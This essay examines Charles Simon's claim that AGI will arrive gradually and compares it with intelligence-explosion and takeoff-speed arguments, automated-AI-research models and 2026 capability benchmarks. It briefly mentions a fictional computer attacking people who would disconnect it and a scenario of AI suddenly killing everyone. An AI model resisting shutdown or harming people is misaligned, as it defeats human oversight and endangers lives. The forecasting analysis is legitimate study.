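# Charles Simon's argument that artificial general intelligence will arrive gradually

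## Charles Simon's case that AGI will come in steps

Charles J. Simon is an engineer and software developer who has argued since 2018 that machines will gain general intelligence one ability at a time, with no sudden moment of arrival. He trained in electrical engineering and computer science and spent most of his career managing teams and writing software. His projects included one of the first digital systems for recording brain waves, he said in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI* in May 2020. His book *Will Computers Revolt? Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2018. He added links to demonstration videos and references to his own software for the second edition in 2021, according to Foreword Reviews' review of the book. Simon also founded a company, FutureAI, to test the book's ideas, where he developed Brain Simulator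 II, a free program that lets other people try their own designs for a thinking machine.

Kirkus Reviews called *Will Computers Revolt?* "bold and rigorous", and Publishers Weekly called it a "welcome contribution". Academic attention has been slight. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists three citations for Simon's 2019 journal article of the same name, which he adapted from one of the book's chapters.

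In that 2019 article, Simon used artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean systems that can do most human thinking tasks at least as well as an average person. In the wider debate, a takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An intelligence explosion, another term from that debate, is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement comes sooner than the last. Simon tends to write of a "singularity", a word he takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2019 he used it for the date at which affordable computers outdo the brain in raw computation. By 2023 he was using it for a sudden arrival of AGI, which he does not expect.

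Simon argues that developers will build the abilities that make up general intelligence one at a time, because each one improves something people already use. He expects these abilities to pass the human level at different times, so nobody will be able to name the day AGI began, and most people won't concede that it exists until machines have plainly overtaken them. Because the change will be gradual, he thinks people will have time to get used to it and steer it.

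### Why the arrival would come in steps

In the 2019 article, Simon wrote that self-awareness "is not an all-or-nothing effect" and would emerge gradually. Partly for this reason, he thought it unrealistic that a computer would suddenly become self-aware and attack the people who threaten to disconnect it, as in a familiar science-fiction plot. He also wrote that a thinking computer would come from years of research, development and training directed at that goal, rather than occur spontaneously. Engineers would at first build only a few huge machines, and AGI would take years to become widespread.

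This makes an accident unlikely, but success could still come abruptly. Physicists worked for years toward a nuclear chain reaction, and the first one still began on one afternoon in December 1942. The slow spread of the machines is also a separate matter, since a machine can remain rare for years after it is first built.

In February 2023, Simon gave a better reason for expecting AGI to arrive in pieces. Simon (2023) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* that AGI needs advances in several fields, including computer science, neuroscience and psychology. Many groups are working on these problems, and each component will appear when somebody works it out. If the problems really are separate, there is no particular reason to expect their solutions to arrive together.

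In August 2020, Simon remarked in AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020) that his Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, already seemed smarter than a three-year-old. He expected it to reach the level of a twelve-year-old, then an ordinary adult, then a genius, and to go on from there, and he thought that every step would seem like a good idea. Five days later he used the same sequence, with a ten-year-old in place of the twelve-year-old, in *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), an article for INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. He added that the benefits of each advance would outweigh any perceived risks.

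The sequence explains why nobody would stop development, since buyers and makers never have an obvious reason to. But it also places intelligence on a single scale, and Simon did not believe intelligence works that way. In the same INFORMS article, he wrote that voice assistants answer questions better than the average three-year-old, and that most narrow AI (software for one kind of problem) falls short of what any three-year-old can do. Both can be true because they concern different abilities. The assistant therefore has no single mental age, and the sequence works only for one ability at a time.

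Simon's most frequent reason was commercial. In the publisher's text for the 2018 ebook, which the bookseller Booktopia reproduces, he predicted that developers would work on each component of intelligence separately because it "will make a definite improvement to applications we are using today". One of his examples was language processing, which developers were improving to make Internet search more useful. He did not spell out this argument in the articles he adapted from the book in 2018 and 2019, but he returned to it in May 2020, when he told AI Time Journal that various "facets of AGI" would appear in existing applications while people argued about whether the result was true AGI.

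Simon made his fullest case that AGI will come in steps in *If It Only Had a Brain*, published by INFORMS in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that a general-purpose model of the surroundings would improve any mobile robot or self-driving car. Better language skills had already changed personal assistants and online search, and a grasp of how things interact would improve automated decisions. A company that has one of these components can sell it without waiting for the others. Simon described the resulting rush to market in *The gradual march to AGI*, a guest article for VentureBeat.

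Simon did not think the market always speeds progress toward AGI. If separate products shared a common data structure, they could interact and bring AGI closer. Without one, as he put it in 2023, "instant gratification may slow AGI's emergence". His example was the self-driving car. Computer vision was not good enough for safe driving, so manufacturers added radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This was sensible for the car, but it reduced the pressure to improve computer vision.

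The commercial argument also has a gap. Simon thought AI most needed the abilities of a small child, but he conceded in the VentureBeat article that these "are not particularly marketable", which was why investors had been unwilling to pay for them. He made much the same concession in *The search for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Simon, 2021). Market demand therefore speeds up work on the abilities that sell, while the ability he considers fundamental has to be developed by somebody with another motive. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress but a weaker reason to expect a smooth approach to the human level, because the missing ability could come late and make several existing ones far more useful at the same time.

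Uneven progress is also why Simon expects no agreed date for AGI's arrival. In a 2023 article for INFORMS, he observed that AI was already superhuman in some areas and behind most three-year-olds in others, and he expected this to continue. He asked who could say whether a system that can pass graduate-level exams but can't make a cup of coffee is a general intelligence. He did not think the existing tests would settle the question. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and Simon objected that ChatGPT could do so only if its makers reprogrammed it to lie about its abilities. Other proposed tests require a machine to make coffee, get through college or assemble flat-pack furniture. Many intelligent people would fail at least one of these for physical or cultural reasons. Simon added that none of the tests seems to cover predicting what will happen next, which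 most children do well.

Simon's own definitions account for some of the difficulty in dating AGI's arrival. In 2019 he required a machine to match an average person at the majority of thinking tasks. By 2023 he was loosely defining AGI as the ability to understand or learn *any* intellectual task that a human being can. A system with a few persistent gaps might meet the first definition but would fail the second, so two people who agreed on every test result could still date AGI's arrival years apart.

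### The route through robotics and common sense

Simon expected general intelligence to come out of contact with the physical world. In *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?*, a 2018 adaptation of the book published by Digital Trends, he pointed out that a person has seen, poured and spilled coffee, while Watson, the IBM system that won *Jeopardy!*, has only "read" about it. He thought common sense would emerge once developers joined abilities on Watson's scale to robots that can sense and act. In the May 2020 interview with AI Time Journal, he said that building an AGI must start with a robotic system, because no system can understand that objects exist unless it has several senses and can handle things.

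Simon's standard example is a three-year-old playing with blocks. The child learns that blocks are solid and don't fall through each other, and that round ones roll while square ones don't, Simon wrote in *Development Philosophy Behind AGI*. She knows that a block still exists when she can't see or touch it. She also learns that a stack has to go up before it can fall down, which gives her a sense of the passage of time. From this she forms an internal model of her surroundings, which she can use to imagine and plan.

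In 2023 Simon said a machine would need three things to do the same: an internal model with itself at the centre, a perception of time, and an imagination to compare possible actions before choosing one. The child interests him mainly because it develops. In 2021 he pointed out that any three-year-old can grow into a four-year-old, and so on up to adult thinking.

Brain Simulator II is his attempt to build such a system. *Introducing Brain Simulator II* (Simon, 2020) describes a layer of simulated neurons that build up charge and fire, roughly as biological neurons do. Modules of ordinary program code sit on top of this layer and handle vision, hearing, speech and movement. The system stores what it learns in a "Universal Knowledge Store", a network that links an object's appearance, the words for it and its other properties.

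A simulated character called Sallie finds its way through mazes in this software. The program records a landmark, the turn taken there and where it led, and can use these records later to reach the same goal. By August 2020 Simon had applied the same three-part record of situation, action and outcome to pushing objects, where a push at the centre moves an object and an off-centre push also turns it. He found this encouraging because he believes the brain applies a small number of basic functions to many problems. Both tasks are much simpler than working in a kitchen. Simon acknowledged that much remained unknown, and said in May 2020 that his team's experimental code had led to numerous dead ends.

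Simon expected AGI to arrive gradually, but he did not expect the AI of his day to grow into it. The press release for version 1.0 of his software, PRWeb's *Brain Simulator II v1.0 Release Adds Features to Speed Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), includes the premise that existing narrow approaches "cannot gradually expand to AGI". He argued that specialised programs would not simply merge, because each stores information in a form the others can't use. Engineers can attach a language program to an image program, but the pair will not combine words and pictures the way a child combines hearing and sight.

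Simon was just as doubtful that enlarging a neural network would lead it to understand the world. In 2021 he called deep learning "a powerful and sophisticated statistical tool" that cannot spontaneously create understanding. Part of his case was biological. Backpropagation, the standard method of training these networks, depends on knowing the strength of every connection and adjusting it precisely, and living neurons offer no way to do that. This is evidence that brains learn differently, but it does not show that a machine has to learn as a brain does. For that, Simon relied on a comparison with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI whose programmers tried to capture a field's knowledge case by case and never managed to cover enough cases.

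So his steps include a change of method. In 2023 he called extending a text system such as ChatGPT to handle several senses, cause and effect, and the passage of time "a daunting prospect". He preferred to start with a data structure that could hold all of these and then add language skills. In publicity for the book's second edition, reproduced in Content Engine's *New Book by AI Expert Focuses on Computers Exceeding Human Intelligence*, he predicted that AGI would emerge within robotics and then spread to most other areas of computing.

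He has kept to this programme. In April 2024 the Future AI Society (2024), a member-supported group that promotes his software, announced plans to add common sense to AI and presented Brain Simulator III as the next step. Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought*, the project's own description, covers a later version that works with linked statements. For example, if dogs have four legs and Fido is a dog, the program concludes that Fido has four legs, and a stored exception allows another dog, Tripper, to have three. The listed aims are close to those of 2020 and include using information from several senses, keeping a live model of the surroundings, and learning from the outcomes of actions. The description contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive.

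### How soon, and how gradual

Simon thought AGI was close, unlike many people who expect it to arrive gradually, and he gave two arguments. The first was that computers powerful enough for AGI might already exist. In the 2018 adaptation for Digital Trends, he counted 56 billion neurons in the human cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and put this at 65% of the brain's computational capacity. Yet Boston Dynamics' robots already moved fluidly using only a few processors, because their designers knew some physics and could write efficient software.

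His second argument concerned the size of the program AGI would need. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and perhaps 1% to 10% of it, or 7.5 to 75 megabytes, defines the neocortex, the part of the brain that people think with. Simon wrote in 2023 that a research team could produce a program at the lower end of that range in a few years if anyone knew what to write. The estimate is loose, since Simon said he did not know the true percentage and acknowledged that the body's structure depends on its chemistry as well as its DNA. A newborn brain also needs years of experience before it can do what an adult's does.

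His forecasts varied from text to text. The last column of the table counts forward from the date of each one.

| Date | Source | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The book, as Kirkus Reviews reports it | Machines exceed human intelligence in 5 to 20 years and are a million times as smart in 30 | 2023 to 2038, then 2048 |
| 2018 | Adaptation for Digital Trends | AGI might come together in as little as ten years | 2028 at the earliest |
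| 2019 | Journal article by Simon | AGI in "just a few decades" | Around mid-century |
| August 2020 | Interview with AI Time Journal | Success within the coming decade, and general agreement perhaps 10 or 20 years later | By 2030, then 2040 to 2050 |
| February 2023 | Article for INFORMS | Perhaps a decade of dispute after credible experts begin to say that AGI is here | No fixed year |

Ten years and a few decades are different forecasts to come from one book within about a year, even if "as little as" marks the first as a lower limit. The 2020 forecast is the most informative because Simon separated the date when AGI exists from the date when most people agree that it does. By that forecast, AGI could be at work throughout the 2030s while most people denied it. The million-fold figure amounts to about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months even spread over the full thirty years,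 so Simon clearly allowed for fast progress once machines reach the human level.

"Gradual" here means without a sharp threshold, so a gradual arrival can still be near and quick. In the 2019 article, Simon compared it to the peopling of the Americas. A population that moves a few miles a year for 2,000 years can cover the whole distance without any individual noticing. He thought the transition to thinking machines would be much faster, taking "only decades or perhaps a century", but would still "seem gradual enough". An even faster transition could also fit his description. If general intelligence consisted of fifty abilities and machines reached the human level in one of them each month, the whole process would take a little over four years, and no single day would mark the arrival of AGI.

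Simon's reasons for expecting AGI soon also fit poorly with his reasons for expecting it in steps. If computers are already powerful enough and the missing program is small, then AGI depends on a discovery, which can come suddenly. In 2023 he said, "All we are waiting for are the insights needed to make it work." In May 2020 he had told AI Time Journal that with the capabilities described in his book, existing AI would "catapult to a new level toward AGI". He did not explain why such an insight would take effect in small steps, except to say that companies would sell each part as soon as it was ready.

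## The case for a sudden takeoff, and how much of it Simon accepts

Simon's reasons for expecting AGI to arrive in steps concern progress up to the human level, while the case for a sudden takeoff is mostly about what happens after that. That case goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 paper imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

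Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made these the central questions of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the Chicago reactor of December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. The physicists drew out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. After a last pull of twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. It climbed that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons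 released immediately had reached the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the reactor shows that a series of small, similar steps can end in a sudden change of behaviour.

He then described three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon stops improving. AI researcher François Chollet is among the critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent a runaway process, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

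In a "combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy is similar, in that people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. The first AIs do a small part of the world's thinking and growth picks up gradually, which gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson. The outcome is still dramatic, since Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

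The argument for an "explosion" rests on a difference between people and software. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its own code or acquire more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky argued that better minds don't become exponentially harder to make, noting that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

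The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question as an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, defines optimization power as the effort put into improving the system and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

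Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance falls by a quarter with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If recalcitrance rises, each doubling takes longer than the last. This feedback therefore makes growth faster than exponential only if improvement also gets easier.

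*Superintelligence 6* argued that Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff was weak. A new AI might be able to exploit unused hardware and written knowledge, but this would be a one-off gain, and developers had probably used it up already. Hardware also keeps improving, but that helps every software project. The case then depends on a huge increase in optimization power, first as people rush into the field and later as the AI takes over the work.

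### What Simon grants

Simon accepts Good's premise. In his 2019 article, he criticised authors who assume that development more or less ends once machines reach the human level. When AGIs can do their own engineering, he wrote, development will become "ever faster, possibly exponentially faster". He saw no reason machines should not be a million times more powerful after another 30 years. He thought a machine a billion times faster than a person, able to take in a lifetime of sensory input in a second, might arrive less than 50 years after the first human-equivalent machine.

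Simon also described how people could enter Good's loop without noticing. When a computer simulates thousands of chip designs and selects the best, the engineers still take credit for the insight. He expected people to keep taking credit once thinking machines ran the process, though their claim would "gradually" lose its relevance.

Simon's numbers fit steady growth, although his wording suggests an acceleration. A million-fold gain in 30 years implies a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, a billion-fold gain, which is about 30 doublings, takes 45 years, consistent with his "less than 50". The table compares this with two other cases that also start with an 18-month doubling time.

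| Doubling time | Thousand-fold gain | Million-fold gain | Billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 18 months | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |
| Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last | 5.7 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Each doubling takes a tenth longer than the last | 24 years | 86 years | 247 years |

In the second case, the step from a million-fold to a billion-fold gain takes about a week. No real machine could follow that series for long. Simon named two limits, the speed of light and the size of atoms, though he thought they left room for a million-fold gain. But a modest change in the doubling time turns his 30 years into six or into most of a century, and he and the believers in an explosion disagree about the doubling time.

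Simon made the billion-fold figure conditional on exponential growth continuing, and did not argue that the doubling time would stay constant. He seems to have had computer hardware in mind. Elsewhere in the article, he expected the price of computing to keep falling, though somewhat more slowly, even as technical progress slowed. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion depends mainly on software and on computers that already exist, so it could happen much faster than hardware improves.

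Even if machines reach the human level one ability at a time, they might improve afterwards at either a constant rate or a rapidly rising one. Simon compared the arrival of AGI with human evolution, pointing out that *Homo sapiens* and *Homo erectus* shared the planet for some 50,000 years, so no individual could have noticed one species replacing the other. This comparison doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, because that change took thousands of generations, whereas software developers can replace a model within months.

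### A slow takeoff that is still fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this test alongside Bostrom's categories.

Like Simon, Christiano expected useful but limited systems to come first. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion to the essay, he wrote that the main disagreement is about the period before powerful AGI exists. He thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably by years rather than months.

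None of this is slow by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At a more normal 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. AI produces about 1% as much as humans four years before it matches their total output, 11% as much two years before, and 300% as much one year after. The whole economy doubles in that last year. It also doubled over the previous four years, once ordinary human growth is included, so the example passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though AI grows from about 1% to three quarters of the world economy in five years.

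Yudkowsky rejected the test's premise. In his main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so the statistics never record a boom. Even in a less extreme scenario, economic output could lag behind AI progress, because a company could use its best models for research before selling them. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of their debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

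Using an earlier model, the researcher Tom Davidson similarly estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still very steep.

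### Models of AI research done by AI

Since 2025, researchers have tried to work out whether the doubling time would shrink if AI took over AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers the case where the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. If better software alone could keep progress accelerating, dangerous abilities might emerge very suddenly, because nobody would have to build more chips first. AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

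The main reply is that AI research also needs computing power, or compute, to test ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first estimate of how serious this problem is, using the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. More thinking can make up for scarce compute when σ is high, but when σ is near zero, the scarcer input limits progress, just as hiring more drivers doesn't move more freight if there are no spare trucks.

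The paper's two models give opposite answers. In the baseline, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could plausibly keep accelerating its own progress on limited compute. The alternative accounts for the growing amount of compute that experiments on the largest models require. In that model σ is about zero, so more and better AI researchers might achieve little without more chips. Neither estimate is firm, because data on research compute and wages were limited. Which model is right depends on how often results from small experiments still hold in very large models, which laboratories could test.

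*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. But the paper also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. While that trend lasted, research would move quickly even if it could go no faster than its supply of chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates improvements in AI's capability from improvements in its efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Simpler models treat research ability as a single quantity. They imply, implausibly according to the paper, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford,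 who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Capability in this sense is close to Simon's picture of abilities that arrive one at a time, but it needn't lead to smooth progress. Suppose research consists of tasks done in sequence, and AI does its share almost instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Even if AI took over the tasks at a steady rate, most of the acceleration would come with the last few.

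This arithmetic ignores the cost of computing. The paper's model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but leaves out limits from training new models and running experiments, so it doesn't resolve the bottleneck objection. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI research is automated, and no clear idea of which data would show how strong the feedback is.

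### Where the forecasters stood in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected automated research to then produce so much progress in one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

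AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel replied that AI research needs such questions less, because laboratories care mainly about whether a method works. He also thought there were many good methods that someone persistent enough could find. His example was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

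A backlog of missed ideas is a good reason to expect a burst of progress, but a weaker reason to expect the burst to sustain itself, since a backlog runs out. The comparison with mathematics may also make rapid progress look more likely than it is, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources than training a large model to see whether an idea works.

Other critics asked whether AI researchers would have a reliable target. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggested several, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He conceded that current AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. Simon would recognise this unevenness. Patel claims that such an uneven system could still be good enough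 at AI research to achieve in one year all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. By this he meant that AI would use a fixed pool of compute so much better that perhaps ten years of progress would happen in six months. He thought there was too little evidence for a higher figure, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, put the same chance above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Both agreed that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

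Christiano's forecast had also become much more urgent. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. His main short-term worry was the growing automation of AI development, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. If superintelligence arrived on that schedule and world output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own 2018 test.

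## How AI progress since 2018 fits the argument

Simon was right that machines would overtake people at different tasks at different times, but mostly wrong about how developers would achieve this. Progress has been much faster than most people would call gradual, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which could make the next steps larger.

### Uneven abilities and no agreed threshold

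In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly gaining the skills that AI research requires. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

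A model's performance can vary even among tasks in one field that take people a similar amount of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on technical tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

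Some gaps have closed quickly. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

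This is the pattern Simon predicted, and it leaves the date of AGI open. Someone could argue that AI had reached the human level by 2026 based on tasks with checkable answers, or that it hadn't based on its judgment. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, took the second view that spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he expected "something like AGI" in three to four years if existing trends merely continued.

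### One model instead of many parts

Simon expected companies to build the parts of general intelligence as separate products, which could combine once they shared a data structure. Instead, companies trained single models that do many things. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes two stages of this training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A model first learns from text, then learns through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

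The abilities of these models tend to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for general ability. That number is meaningful because models that improve at mathematics usually improve at programming too. A new model can be better than the last at nearly every task and still be far worse than people at some of them.

Simon's commercial argument has held up better than his mechanism, since companies did sell each advance as they made it. But demand alone didn't determine which abilities came first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the clearest speed-ups in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, and reinforcement learning is much easier in them because a computer can check the answers.

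Companies have since extended text systems, at least to the senses, a task Simon had found daunting. General-purpose models now accept images and speech as well as text. Robotics developers have also used such models. For its 2023 system RT-2, Google DeepMind took a model already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to output robot movements.

Simon expected AGI to spread from robotics to the rest of computing. RT-2 instead transferred knowledge from a vision-language model trained on web data to robots. Anthropic also places robotics late in AI's development, saying it "might quickly follow" AI that can build its own successors.

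AI therefore didn't need to go through robotics to write most of a company's software or solve a famous problem in mathematics. It might still need robotics for other tasks, since success at mathematics is poor evidence that a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### How quickly the steps came

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

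A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard a task is. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person does. The two hours are how long the task would take a newcomer to the project, such as a contractor, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less.

In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend using 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column of the table is based on the doubling times from that recalculation.

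| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 onward | 196.5 days | About 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 onward | 130.8 days | About 7-fold |
| From 2024 onward | 88.6 days | About 17-fold |

On this version of the test, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of five hours and twenty minutes. Even the slowest rate in the table would multiply the time horizon more than 600-fold in five years. Simon's forecast implied a doubling time of 18 months, but for the power of machines rather than the length of their tasks.

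The pace has surprised specialists too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

The doubling time in the table gets shorter toward the present. An intelligence explosion would produce this pattern, but the periods overlap, and a single speed-up in 2024 would produce it too. Epoch AI tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record and checking how well each one predicted the rest. On three of its four measures, including the time horizon and the ECI, the best fit was a pair of trends with a break between them, the first for ordinary language models and the second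 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast on the second trend.

Epoch AI could not rule out several curves that keep accelerating, because they fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools.

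Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. The change was abrupt. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 6.6 points above the previous best model, more than a year's progress at the old rate. Three months later, o1 added another 6 points. In Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2026, no later record-setting model beat the one before it by more than about 3 points. So the biggest step on the index came from a new training method. Simon had said that AI would need a change of method, but he meant a very different one.

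### What the measures can't show

Whether a step counts as large depends partly on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. The time horizon a little more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is close to the trend. In hours, though, that release added more than all the earlier models combined.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The growth rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*,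 tried different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the time horizons of individual models could be off by a factor of more than two.

The tests also have too few difficult tasks left. In January 2026, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and it now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

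### How large a single step can be

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether AI capabilities can advance suddenly. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks could measure. Todd calculated that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

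Anthropic gave more detail in its technical report on the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Scores on its index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1 point above the trend, within the normal range of error.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Alternatively, AI might have learned general skills for carrying out long tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. He noted that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index,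 which probably gives less weight to programming.

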